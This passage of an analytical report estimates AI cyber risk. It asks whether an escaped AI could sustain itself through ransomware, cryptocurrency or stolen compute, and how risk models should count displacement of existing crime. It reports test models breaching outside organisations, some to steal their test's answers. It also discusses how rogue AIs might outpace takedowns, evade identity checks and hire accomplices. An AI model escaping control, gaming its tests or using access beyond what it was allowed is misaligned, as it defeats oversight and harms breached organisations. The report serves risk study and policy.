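| Spending cryptocurrency | Needs launderers | Needs sellers who ask few questions | Hinders |
| Paying for computing power | A small expense | Cannot run without it | Hinders |

### Labour, copies and arrest

Labour is the AI's biggest advantage. Gangs seem to be short of skilled people, and an AI could do the work itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest network cost a little over $9 an hour. At that price, running one copy around the clock would cost about $83,000 a year, which a single $100,000 ransom would cover. An escaped AI could not rely on OpenAI's prices or hardware, so its costs could be quite different.

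An escaped AI could also run many copies of itself. Cl0p struggled to deal with its MOVEit victims, but an AI with enough computing power could negotiate with all of them at the same time. But each extra copy would bring in less if they all looked for the same easy targets. In the earlier example with a high exploitation rate, a newcomer hit 66 organisations a year. With 100 times the effort, it would hit 4,000, not 6,600, because its copies would compete with each other as well as with the gangs.

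The police can't imprison an escaped AI, so they would be less of a threat to it than to a gang. Many gangs avoid attacking Russian organisations, but an AI would have no reason to spare them, so it would face little competition for those targets.

But an AI can lose its servers, its money and every copy of itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an AI would need in order to keep itself running without human help. To survive attempts to shut it down, it has to start new copies faster than defenders remove old ones:

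> λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose each copy of an escaped AI starts another every ten days on average. If defenders take 20 days to find and remove a copy, the number of copies doubles about every two weeks. If they take five days, it halves every week. Any company that rents a server to an AI can switch that server off, whereas the police may never reach a gang member in St Petersburg.

### Would victims pay an unknown party?

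Extortion depends on the victim believing a criminal's promise, and an escaped AI would have no record of keeping promises. This matters more when the AI promises not to release stolen data than when it promises a decryption key, because the victim can test the key. Victims already doubt that human gangs delete stolen data, and an AI running as many copies on many machines would find it even harder to convince them that none of its copies had kept the files.

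An AI working alone would keep the whole $100,000 ransom, but victims might be less likely to pay an attacker they had never heard of. If fewer than 16% paid, the AI would earn less on average than the affiliate in the earlier example, who averaged $16,000 from each completed attack.

Human criminals who work without a gang's name have the same problem, and they attack anyway. An AI could pretend to be one of them, or join a gang as an affiliate and use its name. LockBit, at least, seems to have accepted plenty of beginners.

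Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, worry that an AI could use a smart contract to hire accomplices who would otherwise doubt that it would pay them. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when certain conditions hold, and normally not even its author can change it. Such a contract might also help an AI sell a decryption key, because a program could check whether the key works, but not a promise to keep stolen files private, because no program can check that every copy is gone.

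Extortion also alerts the victim to the break-in, and the victim may call the police and an incident-response firm. Even a competent break-in may earn nothing. JADEPUFFER's first attack, for example, left the victim no decryption key to buy.

### Cryptocurrency is easier to receive than to spend

An AI can receive cryptocurrency as easily as a person can, because doing so requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, with no bank account or identity document. Marino and Juels cite Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that promoted a joke cryptocurrency called $GOAT in 2024 until the coins in its wallet were worth more than $1 million. They argue that governments would struggle to stop an AI from using such money, because no central authority can freeze a Bitcoin balance or reverse a payment.

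The argument is strongest while the money stays on the blockchain. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and the companies that issue some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze the coins. Marino and Juels acknowledge these limits but warn that an AI could learn to avoid the controls, as human criminals have.

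An AI may not need much ordinary money. Gang members eventually want flats and cars, while an AI mainly needs computing power, which some companies already sell for cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues point out. But the blockchain publicly records every payment, and a payment to a computing company can link the AI's wallet to the machines it runs on, which is what anyone trying to shut the AI down most needs to know.

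### Could an AI pay its own way?

An AI can support itself if its expected income is at least as large as its running costs. Qu and colleagues write this as

> E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

where *R* is income over some period and each *C* is a cost over the same period. The last term covers work wasted on failed attempts, which can be large for an unreliable AI.

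Lawful work might cover these costs for a cheap model. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That $200 would buy less than a day of GPT-6.2 Astra at the price above, but more than a week of a model that costs a dollar an hour, as one did in early 2026. Qu and colleagues also warn that an AI told only to earn money may turn to crime if crime earns more.

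As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no AI that fully sustained itself. They cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of a set of realistic freelance jobs, and note that small errors build up over long tasks. But models have improved a great deal since that test, and an AI needs to be profitable at only one kind of work.

An escaped AI may find it easier to earn money than to spend it on computing power. In an online forum debate about self-sustaining AIs, one participant argued that crimes are hard to stop but payments for computing power are relatively easy to block. The participant also thought such AIs would be easier to detect the more work they did.

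Another participant replied that there are too many untracked AI chips around the world to keep all of them from rogue AIs, and that some countries would probably keep their rules loose. Hacker networks and insurgent groups have survived huge efforts to eliminate them. One person in the debate had rented three servers with eight high-end AI chips each the week before, without an identity check.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The participant who expected rogue AIs to be hard to eliminate also thought the world could keep them away from most chips and that their position would worsen over time. This participant did not claim that AIs of roughly human ability could do significant damage in this way.

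Large models would have more trouble staying hidden. One estimate in the debate was that a very large model might need eight to twelve of these eight-chip servers. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent (an invented figure), twelve servers cost about $1.7 million a year. To cover that with $100,000 ransoms, an AI would need about 17 ransoms a year, or about 84 completed attacks if one victim in five pays. This may be achievable, because the servers could run many copies of the AI at once. But a customer who spends $1.7 million a year and can't prove who they are is easier to notice than one who rents a single machine.

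Qu and colleagues argue that control by governments and cloud companies would affect how common self-sustaining AIs are, but not whether they exist. They add that even a few could matter, as early botnets did. They are probably right that nobody can rule out every such AI, but an estimate of harm depends heavily on whether there are ten or 100,000.

### Stealing computing power instead

An escaped AI could steal computing power directly instead of demanding a ransom, as some human criminals already do. In March 2026 someone stole a digital key to the account that METR, a testing organisation, used to access AI models, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing power and because the models' developer had provided the credits for free.

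A gang would have to complete 30 attacks to collect $600,000 if each ransom were $100,000 and one victim in five paid. Stealing computing power also requires no negotiation, reputation or money laundering, and it works best if the victims never find out, whereas a ransomware gang has to tell its victims what it has done.

However, stolen access can disappear at any moment. METR cancelled the key once it found where the extra usage came from, and has since set up alerts for unusual activity. A stolen key of this kind also gives access only to models on a developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor their use and cut it off. An AI operating independently of its developer would need machines that could run a copy of it.

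An AI looking for computing power would choose different victims than a ransomware gang would. A university laboratory may have plenty of chips but no money for a ransom, so it would not count as an easy target for a gang. One forum commenter concluded that anyone worried about an AI acquiring hardware should focus less on protecting customer data and more on protecting software developers' workstations.

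An escaped AI would still have human rivals. In May 2026, hackers who seemed to want money made heavy use of AI agents to probe METR's public systems. METR thinks they may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. Some displacement is therefore likely, but existing ransomware figures don't show how much.

An AI that stole a laboratory's computing power would usually do less immediate harm than a ransomware attack. The laboratory would face a large bill or lose time on its own machines, whereas a hospital hit by ransomware may have to cancel surgeries. The greater danger is what the AI might do with the computing power afterwards.

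### What were the escaped models after?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had breached outside organisations. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face because they had worked out that it held the answers to their test. Neither how easy Hugging Face was to breach nor how much it could pay explains that choice. The answers would have been almost worthless to a ransomware gang, so gangs' past behaviour would not have helped predict the attack.

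Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). They were trying to complete the tasks they had been given. An escaped AI's choice of targets, and what it takes from them, may therefore depend mostly on its task. A model told to make money would behave much more like a gang than one trying to pass a test, which has no need for a ransom, especially while its developer is paying for its computing power.

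### A scenario with 100,000 rogue AIs

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario posted on the Alignment Forum, imagines a world in which most rogue AIs are looking for money. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about rapid AI progress. The first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download. By November there are about 100,000 of them, with these aims:

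| Aim | Share of rogue AIs |
|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% |
| Miscellaneous, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% |
| Destruction | 3% |

These shares are the author's guesses, but the reasoning behind the 70% is sensible. People give money-making AIs starting funds, and AIs that concentrate on earning can afford to run more copies of themselves. So the AIs that survive longest might be the ones that earn money, even if most escapes had nothing to do with money. Many of the AIs in the scenario still send part of their income to the people who launched them, so they look a lot like automated criminal businesses.

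The destructive 3% would be the hardest to predict from existing crime. In the scenario, they attack organisations that are poorly defended because human criminals usually ignore them, such as disaster relief operations. Few of those victims would otherwise have been attacked.

Kimi K3 met the scenario's first condition, a capable model that anyone can download, roughly on time. But by early December nobody seems to have reported a self-sustaining population of rogue AIs, let alone one of 100,000. The July escapes came from company tests, and the models involved were not trying to make money to sustain themselves.

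Some rogue AIs could be hiding, but 100,000 would be hard to miss. Even at a dollar an hour each, running them would cost $876 million a year, more than all the ransoms Chainalysis traced for 2025. They could earn some of the money legally or steal computing power instead, but thefts or purchases on that scale would probably attract attention.

In the scenario, governments start requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly in early 2027. The companies object because they make good money from rogue AIs. Many countries also make it a crime to pay a rogue AI. In reality, such a law would give extortion victims another reason to refuse. Many of the AIs get around the identity checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people to help them. This outcome is consistent with the view of the forum participants who doubted that anyone could cut rogue AIs off from computing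 power completely.

### Rivals with the same models

Criminals who use AI would share some of an escaped AI's abilities. CTV News reports that criminals already use AI to choose targets by studying companies' websites, and to open negotiations with extortion victims. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says, "It's the humans that we need to watch out for." That fits most attacks so far, but an escaped model could be more capable than any model criminals can get.

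A model that escaped from a leading laboratory might keep its lead over gangs for only a few months, given how closely downloadable models have followed the best closed ones. During that time, it might breach organisations that gangs could not. After that, gangs could run a similar model, and they would also have names that victims recognise, experienced launderers and members in countries that leave them alone.

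An escaped AI would have trouble keeping up with newer models, because training a better version of itself takes far more computing power than running the old one. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a stronger model leaks in early 2027 and quickly replaces most of the rogue AIs already circulating.

An escaped AI could also sell gangs access to company networks instead of competing with them, and then it would not have to persuade any victim to trust it. But access sells for only $439 on average, enough to run a model for 18 days at a dollar an hour. At that rate, access brokers' entire traceable income in 2025, about $14 million, would run about 1,600 copies of the model for a year.

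## How should cyber-risk models count crime that already happens?

An escaped AI that demanded ransoms or sold access would join many criminals already doing the same, and some of the harm it did would have happened without it. Anyone who estimates AI cyber risk in dollars has to decide how to treat that harm. Published models generally subtract existing crime, but they rarely account for new attackers taking victims from existing ones.

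### From capability to expected harm

Most cyber-risk models multiply a few factors together. A general version is:

> expected harm per year = capable attackers × share willing to attack × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 10,000 people have the skill for a certain attack, 1% of them are willing to try it, and each of those tries 20 times a year. If one attempt in ten works and each success costs the victim $1 million, 100 attackers hit 200 victims and cause $200 million of harm a year. Now suppose AI doubles the number of people with the skill and raises the chance of success to 15%. The annual harm rises to $600 million, so AI adds $400 million.

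*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It counts only people who would attempt the attack, so it has no separate factor for willingness. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) treat skill and willingness separately, since many people who could do great damage do not want to.

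An attack usually succeeds only if several steps all work. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 90% brings the total to 59%, so modest help at every step can nearly double the number of victims.

Estimating these factors from an AI's test scores is harder. For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine that criminals had an AI able to solve a particular hacking task. The experts then estimated how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. For the other eight scenarios, language models simulating experts made the estimates.

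In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger rise in harm than the other group did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of success but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, which is the number a modeller most needs to work out how many attackers will compete for the same victims.

### Why subtracting a baseline is not enough

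A model should account for existing crime both as the baseline (the yearly harm that would occur without the AI) and through displacement. A model that subtracts the baseline correctly can still omit displacement.

In the earlier example with a high exploitation rate, criminals hit 6,667 organisations a year before the newcomer arrived. The newcomer hits 66 a year but leaves fewer easy targets for existing criminals, who now hit only 6,623. The total therefore rises by 22. A modeller who simply adds the newcomer's 66 to the original 6,667 would count all 66 as additional victims.

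Multiplying separate factors produces the same error. If the number of attackers doubles and the other factors stay the same, the formula predicts twice as many victims. But when attackers share a limited pool of easy targets, doubling the exploitation rate raises the number of victims by only 20% from the high starting point and by 83% from the low one.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* uses as its baseline a world where AI is too weak to solve even the easiest test task. The researchers built this baseline mostly from data covering the previous two or three years, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. They compare it with a world where every attacker in the scenario uses AI, and call the difference marginal risk. The formula has no term for displacement. Experts may have allowed for competition when they estimated how often criminals would attack, but the formula doesn't require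 it. The language models' explanations for why each attacker would not make many more attempts included the risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to propose common rules for when AI companies should add safeguards. It multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product without AI. The paper calculates that to keep the added harm from a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to limit criminals' access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. All the inputs that describe AI's effect are the researchers' illustrative guesses.

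Displacement would change some of Anterola and colleagues' results much more than others. If existing criminals would have hit two-thirds of the additional victims anyway, the $67 billion estimate for public access would fall to about $22 billion. That is still far above the $1 billion limit, but a developer could meet the limit by cutting criminals' access to 4.5% instead of 1.5%. The lowest threshold they propose would not change, because it depends only on whether a model can complete AISI's whole simulated network attack.

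A simpler method multiplies the total cost of cybercrime by the percentage that AI adds. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in business losses and response costs, and $100 billion in defence spending. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, and even a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion.

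This method already accounts for displacement if the percentage measures the rise in total harm. But a modeller might instead have evidence that AI lets criminals attack 20% faster. In the earlier model, a 20% rise in the exploitation rate produces only 6% more victims from the high starting point and 18% more from the low one. Applied to $500 billion, those increases would add about $29 billion or $89 billion, instead of $100 billion. These figures are rough because the total also includes fraud and defence spending, which may not rise in line with the number of hacked organisations.

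Modellers also have to decide whether the baseline includes the AI that criminals already have. Halstead and Righetti compare a world with a future AI to one in which AI stops improving. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind defines its safety threshold relative to a world without generative AI, while OpenAI specifies no comparison for its thresholds.

The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. If existing models already add $8 billion of harm a year and a new one would raise that to $10 billion, the new model adds $2 billion and AI as a whole adds $10 billion. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the $2 billion figure, while a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs the $10 billion figure. Using only the smaller figure is risky because several developers could each release a model that adds little to what the others have released,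 and no single model would account for most of the harm.

### What a wrong exploitation rate does to an estimate

Gross harm is everything a new attacker does to its victims, and marginal harm is the part that would not have happened otherwise. If each victim loses $1 million and everyone's attacks are equally harmful, the earlier example gives these figures:

| | Criminals exploit most easy targets | Criminals exploit few |
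|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's victims per year | 66 | 179 |
| Gross harm | $66 million | $179 million |
| Displacement | 67% | 9% |
| Marginal harm | $22 million | $162 million |

Gross harm is three times too high in the first case but only about 10% too high in the second. A modeller without an estimate of the exploitation rate cannot tell which correction to make.

A modeller could count the newcomer's victims correctly but still use the wrong displacement. In the first case, using 9% instead of 67% gives about $60 million, nearly three times the true figure. In the second, using 67% instead of 9% also gives about $60 million, which is little more than a third of the true figure. The same published estimate could therefore be far too high or far too low, and readers couldn't tell which from the estimate alone.

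The error grows if the modeller also has to predict the number of victims, as anyone assessing an unreleased AI must. Someone who assumes light exploitation when it is heavy would predict $162 million of marginal harm instead of $22 million. The opposite mistake would understate the harm by $140 million. This second mistake is more worrying at present because there are signs of unused access and overworked gangs.

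### Ransoms leave out most of the harm

Ransom payments, which tracing firms total every year, are a poor guide to harm, as the attack on Jaguar Land Rover showed. Halstead and Righetti cite three scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which ransomware spreads by itself through companies around the world. Total losses range from $85 billion to $193 billion, mostly from lost production and consumption. Extortion accounts for only $1 billion to $2 billion.

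Ordinary attacks also cost victims more than criminals collect, though on a smaller scale. If 100 companies each lose $1 million, including any ransom, and 20 of them pay $100,000, the criminals collect $2 million from $100 million of harm. If only ten pay, the criminals' income halves, but the harm hardly changes.

Even the $500 billion estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues excludes hard-to-measure costs, such as interrupted business, unavailable public services, and deaths. It would leave out most of the harm to patients after the attack on Synnovis, the London pathology provider.

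Some attackers are not after money. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major computer worms released between 1999 and 2017 and found a clear financial motive for only four. Some of the other attackers seem to have wanted to damage a particular target, cause widespread disruption or prove their skill.

An attacker like this can add harm even when it hits an organisation that a gang would have hit anyway. The calculation then needs two losses:

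> marginal harm = victims × (loss the newcomer causes − displacement × loss a gang would have caused)

If both losses are $1 million, this again gives $22 million in the heavy-exploitation case. But suppose the newcomer destroys data instead of locking it, as the AI did in JADEPUFFER's first attack, and each victim loses $3 million. The marginal harm is then 66 × ($3 million − 0.67 × $1 million), or about $154 million, which is seven times as much even though displacement is still 67%.

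### When cheaper attacks change the pool

The displacement formula uses the pool of easy targets that gangs exploit today, but cheaper attacks would enlarge that pool. In the earlier example, cheaper attacks let a newcomer hit another 196 organisations. If these were small companies that lost $100,000 each, the marginal harm would rise from $22 million to about $42 million. The number of additional victims would rise tenfold, but the harm would only about double because the new victims are smaller.

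Models that multiply existing crime by some factor work poorly for new kinds of victims. If nobody attacks a certain type of organisation now, the baseline is zero, so the model predicts zero attacks whatever the factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* acknowledges this problem and gives the example of unskilled hackers who start using AI to attack a uranium plant's industrial systems. A modeller would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts without past attacks as a guide.

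The same study offers weak evidence about where the new victims might be. It found no clear sign that AI would help ransomware criminals move up to larger, better-defended companies. In its simulations, AI greatly increased successful attacks on small companies but only modestly increased those on large ones. This is what one would expect if AI made smaller targets worthwhile, but the estimates for large companies came from language models, not human experts.

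The study also leaves out new defences that organisations might adopt in response, on the grounds that attackers will probably take up AI faster. If defenders later catch up, a model with updated attack costs but the old repair rate will overstate the harm.

### Worms do not depend on easy targets

WannaCry and NotPetya, probably the two most damaging cyberattacks so far, were worms. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think either could plausibly have caused around $100 billion with modest changes to the code.

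A worm can hit victims who couldn't pay a ransom, and far more victims than gangs could have reached first. The Lloyd's scenarios involve between 250,000 and 613,000 infected companies. If gangs would have attacked 10,000 of those companies that year anyway, displacement would be 4% at most. Poor security may still help worms spread, and WannaCry infected only Windows computers that lacked an update. But a gang that attacks a few hundred companies a year does little to reduce the number of computers without updates.

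Such worms have been rare because they are hard to make. Halstead and Righetti identify the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", attack code that can take control of more than ten million computers without their users doing anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and both attacks followed within about two months.

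Many people would probably release worms if they could. Lone hackers did so regularly until about 2005, when better email filters and automatic updates made it much harder. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use contains only two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came from states.

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiply the chance that it can make such a worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it. Calling the result *p*, they calculate:

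> chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₅)

They multiply the chance of at least one attack by the damage from one attack, then subtract the baseline. For example, if existing attackers have a 12% chance of releasing a worm this year and newly capable hackers have an independent 33% chance, the chance of at least one attack is 41%. Adding the two would give 45%, which double-counts the cases where both attack. The model therefore allows for one kind of displacement, between attackers who might each release the first worm. It ignores later attacks because the first might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security.

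In the study's next scenario, AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers each develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. By the study's rough estimate, there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 would gain this ability. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI and use it without safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in summer 2025, had 21 respondents, eight of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, only four of them experts.

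Combining the answers on skill and willingness with damage of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack, the study finds that the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from a first major worm. The first wave also answered questions about the overall risk in 2026:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, without further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
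| The same, with AI that can help make elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI that can help make elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both ways of asking the question suggest the risk would rise roughly three- to fivefold. The dollar amounts in the last two rows are less reliable. Halstead and Righetti consider a baseline of $10 billion or more implausible, since damage from major worms has averaged around $1 billion a year since 2009. If respondents overestimated the baseline tenfold, they probably overestimated the dollar increase too. With so few experts, a single changed answer could also move the median noticeably.

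At the time of the survey, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks. That changed with Mythos in 2026. The median expert had expected AI to reach the study's threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, and they could not rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the threshold.

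Such a model may now exist, since the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests. Those tests measure how well a model breaks through a company's network, which is a different skill from writing an exploit that works on ten million computers. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ordinary hackers can make elite exploits with Kimi's help.

One of the study's simplifications tends to raise its estimate of the risk, and another tends to lower it. The main calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders, although Halstead and Righetti expect software makers to use it to fix flaws too. They think the danger would be greatest in the first two weeks to three months, before most users have installed the fixes. The study also covers only worms that cannot change their own code after release. A worm that carried an AI model could work out a different attack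 for each computer it reached, and might spread through ordinary weaknesses without any elite exploit.

Other catastrophic attacks face more obstacles than worms do. Halstead had earlier told Transformer that an attack on the most important infrastructure sets "a very high capability bar" because it involves many different tasks in unfamiliar systems. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on the *Threat Modeling* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI, says a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is around 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. Such an attack may be very unlikely, but we can infer almost nothing about its probability from the number of easy targets that ransomware gangs have left.

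Rare, large attacks therefore need a separate calculation. A thousand $1 million attacks a year and a 10% annual chance of one $10 billion attack both amount to $1 billion of expected harm a year. Displacement might remove two-thirds of the expected harm from the smaller attacks but hardly any from the large one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* asks experts for average values and concedes that people find it hard to judge extreme events this way. It suggests modelling these events separately and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount.

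### What should modellers measure?

Researchers could measure displacement without knowing how many easy targets exist. They would follow a sample of organisations and record whether criminals attacked each one before its owners secured it.

Researchers might start with 10,000 organisations that looked like easy targets in a scan a year ago. If criminals have since hit 400 of them and owners have fixed another 4,000 before any attack, displacement is 400 out of 4,400, or 9%. If criminals have hit 5,200 and owners have fixed 2,600, it is 67%. Old scans would work better than new ones, because researchers who find a vulnerable hospital today ought to warn it, and the warning would speed up the repair. A bigger difficulty is that some victims keep attacks secret. If half of the victims in the first example had done so, the true number would be 800 and displacement about 17%.

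A modeller would need several other measurements as well:

| Measurement | Use in the model |
|---|---|
| New easy targets each year | Shows whether new flaws or cheaper attacks are enlarging the pool |
| Failed attempts as well as successful ones | Gives the chance of success |
| Repeat attacks on the same organisation | Shows how often an attack removes an easy target |
| Full loss per victim, including downtime and harm to the public | Replaces ransom payments as the measure of harm |
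| Revenue and sector of AI-enabled attackers' victims | Shows whether they hit organisations that gangs ignore |
| AI's cost and success rate against networks with active defenders | Links test results to real attacks |
| Share of hackers who can make an elite exploit with AI's help | Shows how close AI is to removing the bottleneck for worms |
| Time until most users install an urgent update | Shows how long a worm could spread |

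Failed attempts may be the hardest of these to count. Criminals who talk about their work mostly describe their successes, and organisations can report only the attacks they notice. Insurers and incident-response firms hold better records of losses, but their clients are not typical of all victims.

Yearly totals cannot replace these measurements. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that cybercrime data is too incomplete to show a gradual rise caused by AI, and an extra $1 billion would go unnoticed when estimates range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware samples, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in the labour market for fraud. If scam operations stopped hiring people to write messages, for instance, AI might have taken over the work.
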